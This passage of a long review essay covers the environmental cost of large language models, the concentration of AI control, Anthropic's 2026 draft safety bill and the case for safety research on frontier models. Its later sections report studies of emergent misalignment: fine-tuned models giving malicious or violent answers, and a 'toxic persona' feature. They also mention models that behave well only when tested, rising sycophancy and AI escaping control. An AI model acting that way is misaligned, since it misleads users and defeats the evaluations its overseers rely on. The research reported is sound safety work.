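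The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate the total energy Google's prompts use. A small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy.

Google's emissions figure also depends on its use of market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean power it buys and gives Google an average of 94 grams of CO₂e per kWh. Location-based accounting, which uses the mix of power on the local grids, gives 345 grams. Using that figure would raise the estimate for a median prompt from 0.03 grams to about 0.09.

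Mistral, a French AI company, worked with a consultancy and France's ecological transition agency on a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports totals of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and 281,000 cubic meters of water after 18 months of use. These totals include server manufacturing. Training and inference together caused 85.5% of the emissions, according to TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create*, but the published total does not separate the two.

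| | Google, Gemini app | Mistral, Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Median text prompt | Reply of 400 tokens |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions | 0.03 g CO₂e | 1.14 g CO₂e |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Left out | Training, external networks, users' devices | Training, users' devices |

Mistral's emissions per request are 38 times Google's. The accounting choice explains a factor of about three. Differences in reply length, hardware and how busy the machines were probably explain much of the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

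Mistral's study supports the claim that running larger models has a greater environmental impact. In its benchmarks, a model ten times bigger had roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens. For sparse models, this link is weaker in both training and use.

### Why total demand keeps rising

Energy per request has fallen quickly. Google reports a 33-fold drop for the median Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025, mostly from improvements to the models. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

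Total demand has risen anyway. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts data centers' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. These totals include data centers that have little to do with AI. Use by AI-focused centers grew by 50% in 2025. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports another forecast that use will rise from 447 TWh in 2025, a lower estimate than the IEA's, to 565 TWh in 2026.

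Total energy use is the number of requests multiplied by the average energy per request, which depends on what people ask for. The IEA says that making a video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. A hypothetical service that handles 1,000 simple prompts at 0.24 Wh each uses 240 Wh. A year later, each type of task needs a tenth of the energy, but the service handles three times as many requests, and 2% of them are agent tasks that use a thousand times as much energy as a simple prompt. The total is now about 1,500 Wh, roughly six times as much as before.

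Efficiency may itself cause some of this growth, because people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Patterson and colleagues conceded in a footnote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so increase energy use. It is hard to say how much of the recent growth would have happened without the efficiency gains. Efficiency is not keeping pace with demand now, though it has in the past. Patterson's team cited research showing that data centers' energy use had risen by only 6% since 2010 while their computing capacity grew by 550%.

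### Water and local effects

Water figures are less reliable than those for electricity. Stanford HAI's report says that a year of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o may use more water than 12 million people drink, but the institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), gives 1.2 million. Estimates also differ in what they count. Google's 0.26 mL covers water evaporated to cool its data centers, while Epoch AI's estimate of 754 million liters for training Grok 4 includes water used to generate the electricity.

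Using water does the most harm where it is scarce, so a data center's location often matters more than total water use worldwide. Google says that its new data centers in places with high water stress will use air cooling. Air cooling uses more electricity, which is partly why the company cools with water elsewhere.

Data centers also affect local power supplies and electricity prices. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The IEA finds that a new data center can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. Where supply is tight, the utility may have to build power plants and lines, which can raise everyone's bills. Data centers often request larger connections than they need at first, so a utility may also spend money on demand that arrives late.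 Communities increasingly oppose new projects for these reasons.

### Who pays and who benefits

Bender and colleagues' deepest environmental objection concerns fairness. They argue that climate change reaches the world's most marginalized communities first, and that those communities are the least likely to benefit from large language models. They ask whether it is just for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Marginalized people in rich countries face both more pollution and more of the harm from biased models. They write that rising costs therefore "doubly punish" marginalized people. On this view, showing that a model's total benefits exceed its total harms is not enough to justify it,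 because the benefits and harms fall on different people.

The usual reply is that any one model or request has a tiny effect. GPT-3's 552 tonnes were about one part in 60 million of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions, far too little to change the fate of an island. This is a good reason not to feel guilty about a text prompt, but it is a weaker defense for an industry, whose emissions are the sum of many such small amounts. The IEA expects data centers' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation but more than a third of what air travel emitted in 2018.

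Another reply is that technology companies pay for clean power. They signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Strubell and colleagues had objected that renewable power is limited and might be better used for a family's home than for a neural network. Patterson and colleagues answered that long-term contracts increase the supply by helping to pay for new wind and solar farms. That is a fair point, but companies are also building gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, because grid connections take so long.

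Patterson's team also disputed the claim about who benefits. Google's 600-billion-parameter translation model improved translation into English from 100 languages, with the largest gains for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Training it emitted 4.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Large models can therefore help people who are underrepresented on the web, and "Stochastic Parrots" drew too sharp a contrast between English speakers and everyone else. But better translation does not make up for climate harms such as flooding, and the people who suffer those harms still have little say in what gets built.

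The argument is now strongest at the local level, where it is easiest to identify who is harmed. A household near a data center may face higher bills or live beside a gas plant, while most of the data center's customers live elsewhere. Governments can address this without deciding whether large models are worthwhile, for example by setting electricity tariffs that charge data centers for the grid upgrades they require.

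### Environmental cost and existential safety

The ordinary environmental harm from a training run is not among the catastrophes that existential-safety researchers study, or the catastrophic risks that the labs' safety frameworks are meant to manage. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concerns it either. These researchers and labs may still care about this harm, and a company can address it elsewhere. Google, for instance, publishes its energy figures in environmental reports and engineering papers.

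Safety measures can still affect energy use. Delaying the training of a frontier model saves electricity during the delay, unless the lab uses the same chips for something else. A limit on pretraining loss, such as the one Pachocki proposed, would still let companies use more energy by serving more requests with their existing models. The two communities' aims can also conflict over efficiency. A method that halves the energy needed to train a given model could lower emissions, but it also lets a lab train a more capable model with the same electricity.

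## How the cost of scale concentrates control of AI

The chips, data centers and staff needed for a large model cost far more than its electricity, and few organizations can pay for them. Ethics researchers therefore object that scale gives a few companies control of AI, whatever its effects on bias or emissions. Existential-safety researchers also worry about concentrated control, but fear different consequences and often favor different remedies.

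### From training costs to dependence

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) puts the cost of training a large model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, more than almost any academic researcher can spend. Nvidia's H100 chip then cost up to $40,000, so buying ten thousand, the number assumed in the GPT-3 calculation, would have cost up to $400 million. Most developers rent chips instead, usually from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

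The largest technology companies can afford to buy their own AI chips. Meta spent an estimated $18 billion on them in 2024. For 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of that is for AI, and much of the AI share pays for answering users' requests rather than for training.

These costs affect what researchers study and where they work. Varoquaux and colleagues note that reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, and that good practice means running each experiment many times. A university lab that can't afford this has to find a company to provide the computing or choose another topic. Many researchers leave for industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from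 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Researchers call the gap in computing power between companies and universities the compute divide. A study quoted by Varoquaux and colleagues found that as the gap opened, purely academic teams became rarer in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially on foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt). The study reported only that the two changes coincided. High salaries and the chance to work on widely used products also draw people to companies, so cheaper computing might not bring them back to universities.

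Startups depend on the same few companies for funding and computing power. Three large cloud providers supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and startups paid as much as 80 to 90% of their early funding to cloud providers, so much of the money returned to the industry it came from. A startup that builds on another company's model also risks having to compete with that company. Jasper sold a writing assistant that ran on GPT models licensed from OpenAI, and then OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which did much the same thing.

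### Capture of research and regulation

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, calls the effect on research "capture". In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power owned by a few companies, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. These companies can therefore influence what universities study and what the public learns about AI. She compares them to the US military, which funded much of American science during the Cold War and used its position to punish dissenters.

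If Kaplan is right about the contribution of better algorithms, technique matters more now than that account allows. But this doesn't help outsiders much, because discovering the algorithms takes a lot of computing power and the labs often keep them secret.

*AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of a report by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that concentration is already causing harm. It says officials treat technical staff as the experts when nurses want a say in how hospitals use AI or parents oppose face recognition in schools. The chapter describes the pursuit of scale as a choice that kept a handful of companies in control of the market.

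Varoquaux and colleagues support this with examples of useful AI that needs little computing power. In one medical study, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizure outcomes in epilepsy as well as deep learning did. A robot that could serve dishes and do other household tasks used a vision model with 11 million parameters. These examples show that hospitals and universities could depend less on large companies, but not that small models can replace large ones at writing software or proving theorems.

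The ethics researchers' most disputed claim is that talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute argues that when AI is supposed to solve everything, it takes priority over every other goal. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centers, arguing that people would not coordinate to stop climate change and that AI had the best chance of solving it. On this view, warnings of extinction have a similar effect because they also portray AI as immensely powerful. They encourage governments to race against China and reduce the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

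Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made the argument again in two interviews in late 2026. In the first, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company leaders advertise superintelligence instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws won't make them liable. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a podcast interview, she said the warnings contain a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to talk this way because they were preparing to go public and wanted defense contracts.

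Gebru added that the companies were now using the same talk as an excuse not to sell shares. If both selling and not selling count as evidence of self-interest, the theory is hard to test. She also recalled Elon Musk telling her in 2015 that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human. That was years before anyone had a chatbot like ChatGPT to sell, so marketing cannot be the whole origin of the fear. But a sincere fear can still be useful to a company, and the capture argument requires only that it be useful.

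Given what AI can do in 2026, the emphasis on faulty systems now also weakens the case against concentration, because it matters more who controls the systems if they are powerful.

### Concentration as a catastrophic risk

Existential-safety researchers fear that competition among a few leading developers could become a race in which each company shortens its safety tests because a rival might release a model first, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. These researchers also fear that a company or government with much stronger AI than anyone else could use it to seize power, because AI systems might not refuse orders as the soldiers and officials that rulers have always needed can.

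Reducing both dangers at once is hard. A single developer would have nobody to race against but would be in the best position to seize power. If there were a hundred developers, they could keep one another in check, but any of them might make a catastrophic mistake, and regulators would struggle to watch them all. Some existential-safety researchers therefore see an advantage in having only a few developers. Inspectors can visit a small number of large data centers, and a few chief executives can agree on limits like those Pachocki proposed. The high cost of training helps keep the number of developers small and makes a leading model harder to copy.

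The two communities' views conflict most over the concentration of control. A licensing system that only large labs could afford might reassure someone who fears an uncontrolled AI, but it would entrench the companies that the AI Now Institute wants to weaken. Giving universities and small companies much more computing power would reduce dependence on those companies, but it would also increase the number of developers who could build something dangerous. The institute also criticizes export controls on AI technology as a product of arms-race thinking, while some existential-safety researchers support them because they slow a competitor.

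The argument for having few developers depends on someone being able to oversee them. A small group of companies is easy to find and inspect, but companies that can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers can also afford extensive lobbying.

### Cheaper training and Chinese open-weight models

Capable models have spread beyond the richest American companies despite high costs. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, announced a model that was comparable to OpenAI's latest release and had taken a fraction of the computing to train. Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17% in a day. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and only months behind the leading models. A university can study and modify them without an American lab's permission.

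The AI Now Institute replied in 2025 that DeepSeek had not changed who held power. The low cost figure covered only the final training run, and frontier work still took enormous amounts of computing. Many people believed DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, in which case its low cost depended partly on OpenAI's spending. Cheaper AI also increases demand for cloud services, which the big companies sell. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

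Universities can remain behind the leading labs even as training gets cheaper. Suppose a leading model costs $300 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After three years the cost is about $11 million, so a university with $10 million can match the model slightly later. By then the leading labs have trained several better ones. The university can do useful research on bias or medical uses with its model, but it can't check what a lab says about the dangers of its newest system.

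Open-weight models shorten this delay from years to months because another developer has already paid for the training. The university then depends on that developer, which chose the training data and may stop publishing its models. The evidence supports a narrower claim than critics often make: high costs concentrate control over the newest models and the direction of research, but do much less to stop other people from using and adapting capable AI.

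### The bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026

A draft law provides a test of the charge of regulatory capture. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- **Blocking a model:** The Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal court. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
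- **Independent evaluators:** Evaluators would register with the department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.
- **State laws:** The bill would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for AI models. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

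The most prominent critics came from the AI safety community and preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

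The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws as Anthropic's draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had judged that an earlier version of the Act would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim considers its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

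*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. Cimino said that a few congressional offices wanted to see the company's policy proposals as legal text, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that courts needed a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. He promised to revise the wording on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

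Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears AI catastrophe, was not satisfied and wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterward. Cimino had compared the blocking procedure to emergency powers in workplace safety, but mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz takes the danger of political abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

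The draft fits Gebru's description of self-policing well, since a lab could choose and pay the evaluator that gave the government much of its information about the lab. Another common version of the capture charge, that large companies ask for burdensome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, is a poor fit because critics of this draft complained that it demanded too little. The draft's grounds for blocking a model leave out discrimination and pollution, which supports the AI Now Institute's point about a narrowed debate. But the draft would have left in place the civil-rights laws that people harmed by a biased system can use.

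In its other lobbying, Anthropic opposed a federal bill in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. In April 2026 it opposed an Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, that would have shielded developers from liability for some disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, according to Fortune (2026). These positions are evidence against treating the AI industry as a single lobby. They also make the October draft harder to defend. The American Bazaar (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, and its safety-minded critics thought its own draft was not rigorous enough.

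Those critics opposed the bill because they feared catastrophe, which also weakens the claim that such fear mainly serves the companies. But opposing a company's bill takes less money than winning elections, and even the campaign for stricter rules relies partly on money from a scaling lab. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, while a rival group funded by billionaires planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation.

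## Why some existential-safety researchers work on the largest models

Existential-safety researchers at scaling labs justify working there by saying they need to study the most capable systems. Critics, many from the same community, reply that this work has brought the danger closer.

### Anthropic's argument for frontier research

Anthropic made the case at length in *Core views on AI safety*, which it published in March 2023. The argument has five premises:

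1. AI will keep improving as developers spend more compute on training.
2. The most serious dangers may arise only in systems with nearly human ability, and researchers can do little about them without such systems.
3. Some safety methods work only on large models.
4. Safety methods and problems change as models grow, and researchers need to know how.
5. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.

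Anthropic concludes that safety research needs an institution that can work with frontier models and also gives priority to safety.

To support the premise about improvement, Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of early 2023 had taken about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further thousandfold increase within five years, and many of its staff felt that this could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

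Models have since quickly become more capable, as Anthropic expected, but most have needed far less compute than that forecast suggests. Fifty times GPT-3's compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only about six times that amount. "Large" in the other premises is therefore better read as "capable".

The premise about nearly human systems rests on an analogy with chess. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but not vice versa. Similarly, people may be unable to recognize harmful plans made by a system that plans better than they do. Some faults also appear only in capable models. A model that can't detect that it is being tested can't behave well just to pass the test, so researchers can't use a weak model to check whether a safety method would catch that kind of deception.

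Anthropic cites Constitutional AI and debate as examples of methods that need large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. In debate, models argue against each other to help a person judge. Both methods fail if the model is a poor critic. The evidence for a fixed size threshold is weaker. Anthropic's researchers reported one for models correcting their own bias, but later work disputed it.

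Anthropic thought that access through a programming interface was not enough for its safety research, because work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning required developing models in-house. It did not claim that all safety research needs the largest models. It also planned to deliberately train dangerous traits into small models, because they are too weak to do much harm.

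This reasoning gives a safety lab a strong motive to keep up with its rivals. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" in the period before human-level AI, subject to strict safety conditions. He argued that the company would lose most of its chance to contribute if a major training run failed or it missed a change in methods.

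### Whether others would have built large models anyway

The argument also depends on the premise that other developers will build such models anyway. If nobody else would, the safest choice would be not to build them. Anthropic came close to stating this premise when it wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected.

EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, used the same premise in *Why Release a Large Language Model* to defend giving such models away. It listed six large models that other organizations had already built, including Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0, and concluded that trying to keep the technology from dangerous people was futile. It also cited its co-founder Connor Leahy's view that delaying release would not protect public discussion from machine-written text. Leahy has since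 become a prominent campaigner against the race to superintelligence.

Safety researchers had done much to start this trend. In 2017 Dario Amodei oversaw a team at OpenAI that was training programs with human feedback, beginning with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to apply the method to a system that could discuss human values, and in 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that this required a stronger language model. Anthropic says its founders worked on scaling partly to produce AI that could read and write and so engage with human values.

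Hao's history of OpenAI reports that after GPT-2, Amodei argued for scaling as fast as possible while delaying release, so that OpenAI would have a lead over less careful developers. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Members of the team that founded Anthropic in 2021 had worked out the scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3 before leaving OpenAI after a dispute with its management.

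Other companies also built bigger models. Nvidia introduced one with 8 billion parameters in 2019, five times as many as GPT-2. But according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Nvidia had based it heavily on GPT-2, and the code Nvidia published then helped others train large models. Hao reports that after GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta asked for the means to build something similar, but that their executives held back until ChatGPT appeared. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, a former leader of OpenAI's safety work, circulated a memo on the benefits of scaling language models, and GPT-3 led the lab to put more resources into them.

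The premise is clearly true in 2026, when several American and Chinese companies would carry on if any one of them stopped. It was much less certain in 2019, and people who feared advanced AI helped make it true. They may only have made it true sooner, since someone would probably have tried the experiment eventually, but the timing matters to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

### Whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly

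Some existential-safety researchers build large models because they can't reliably predict those models' dangers from smaller ones. Anthropic argued that such predictions often fail because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. In one of its examples, smaller models scored close to 0% on adding three-digit numbers, while a larger one scored 80%.

Part of this abruptness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴, which is 6% when *p* is 0.5 and 81% when *p* is 0.95. The score rises thirteenfold even though accuracy on each digit has not quite doubled. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found this kind of smooth improvement behind apparent jumps.

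That helps forecasters only if they know which smooth measurement to watch. Someone worried about a cyberattack cares whether the whole attack works, and may not know in advance which steps to score separately. In a 2023 online discussion of *Core views*, an Anthropic employee took a middle position, saying that even abrupt changes usually happened over about a tenfold increase in compute, but that the company couldn't rule out faster ones.

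### Emergent misalignment in large and small models

Research on emergent misalignment provides a more direct test, because several teams have studied the same effect in models of very different sizes. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They trained it further on a small set of about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

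Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the original team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

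Betley's team worked outside OpenAI. It trained GPT-4o through the company's fine-tuning service, which is open to customers, and also found a strong effect in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The discovery therefore required capable models, but the researchers did not have to work at a scaling lab to make it.

OpenAI's own researchers could go further by studying GPT-4o's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that breaks this activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was one they called a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

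The team also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. Versions without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard ones. The researchers could read the model's reasoning, which sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy". Outsiders had no access to GPT-4o's internal activity or to the versions without safety training.

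But outsiders can do similar experiments on small open models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. On 168 questions about other subjects, 26.8% to 34.5% of the answers were misaligned. The training data came from Turner and colleagues, who had already reported the effect in a model with half a billion parameters.

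The two researchers, at a university in Lahore, then looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. They replaced the output of five selected heads with that of the same heads in the original model. In the financial version, this cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing randomly chosen heads did not help. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

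Small models also let researchers check a claim repeatedly with little compute. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice and then on good advice, and about 40 good examples seemed to restore its good behavior. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Wang and colleagues had found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior in GPT-4o, and researchers should check that result in the same way.

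### How the effect changes with parameter count

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and, for comparison, another on secure code. The models then completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

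Among the open models trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned in both training runs. The size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with parameter count, mostly because of the models above 200 billion. Researchers who had trained only small general-purpose models on insecure code could easily have missed the effect.

By contrast, when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, although the larger ones still changed more (a correlation of 0.90). Some of this is unsurprising, because the test included questions about human safety.

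Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, removed test questions that resembled the training data. They tried 13 datasets on eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). A 14-billion-parameter model had the highest score, 0.565, though part of that may reflect a general loss of ability. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.306. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 32-billion-parameter one.

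Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but they tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, so their finding is compatible with the Jerusalem results. The two newest models changed least, which suggests that design and training may matter more than size within that range. The choice of training examples matters too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary conversations into the bad advice used to train models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment.

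### Access to large models and the decision to build them

This research supports part of Anthropic's argument, because a capable model helped reveal the problem and the effect of insecure code changes with model size. But most of the later work on causes and remedies used models that anyone can download, including one with 671 billion parameters.

Outsiders are at a disadvantage mainly when a model is available only on its developer's servers. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the skill they were teaching. OpenAI's service did not let them save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they trained it more slowly, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

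A company could give outside researchers more access to its frontier models, and a law could require it to. So the need to study these models doesn't by itself show that safety researchers should build them. The better argument for working inside a lab is that employees can study a model before its release and change how the company trains the next one. Anthropic makes this point when it says that a safety organization should be able to put new research into real systems quickly.

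Experiments on emergent misalignment also can't test the most important premise, because researchers cause the misalignment deliberately and it is usually easy to see in the model's answers. Anthropic's greatest worry is a system with nearly human-level abilities that hides its aims, and success with a 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that the same methods would expose one.

### The objection that safety research speeds up AI

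When *Core views* appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2023, many replies were about competition between AI companies. One commenter wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both claimed to care about safety, were speeding up AI by competing. Another thought Anthropic deserved credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, even though an earlier release could have brought it investment and attention. Others replied that holding a model back has limited value, because rivals hear what it can do and then know that the same thing is possible.

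Even interpretability research, which studies how models work, can help people build better ones. A commenter pointed to Hyena, a design from a Stanford lab meant to process long texts with much less computation. Its creators said they couldn't have designed it without progress in interpretability, and they cited work associated with Anthropic. An Anthropic employee replied that the company did not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish.

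A commenter also objected that no evidence could count against Anthropic's strategy. An employee had said that staff views averaged out to roughly equal chances that making AI safe would be easy, difficult or impossible. If safety is easy, scaling does little harm. If it is difficult, research on large models helps, and if it is impossible, those models provide the proof. The commenter wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and first work out which abilities had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and why. The commenter saw no reason to expect the company to understand the next models if it could not explain existing ones.

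The employee agreed that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic case was "absolutely terrifying", and said that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very strong evidence that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy later set similar conditions for further development. But the employee defended research aimed at the easier cases, because it might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%.

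Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI before leaving, has defended that work against the charge that it sped up AI development. He argues that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have been more abrupt once they found out. This is reasonable, but it depends on how people respond to the earlier warning. ChatGPT alerted governments and safety researchers, but it also attracted investors and competitors.

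If early scaling brought dangerous AI forward by two years, it was justified only if the research it made possible was worth more than two extra years of preparation by everyone. The disagreement rests on this comparison, which nobody can make precisely. The small-model experiments weaken the case for early scaling because they show that some useful work was possible without the largest models. The results for models above 200 billion parameters support early scaling.

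### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

To judge what research at the labs has achieved, we need to distinguish safer models from models that are simply better at most things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether common safety benchmarks make this distinction. They combined the results of 12 ability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

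| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

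A lab could raise its scores on the first four just by training a more capable model. Correlations with training compute were similarly high. QuALITY and GPQA matter especially because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, one of the approaches Anthropic was most optimistic about. A higher score on either could mean people had become better at supervising the model, or only that the model knew more.

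The sycophancy result supports Anthropic's side. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so researchers who looked only at weak models would have underestimated the problem. Ren and colleagues also found that scores on most of the bias benchmarks they tested did not closely track models' ability, so ethics researchers' measurements were less open to this criticism.

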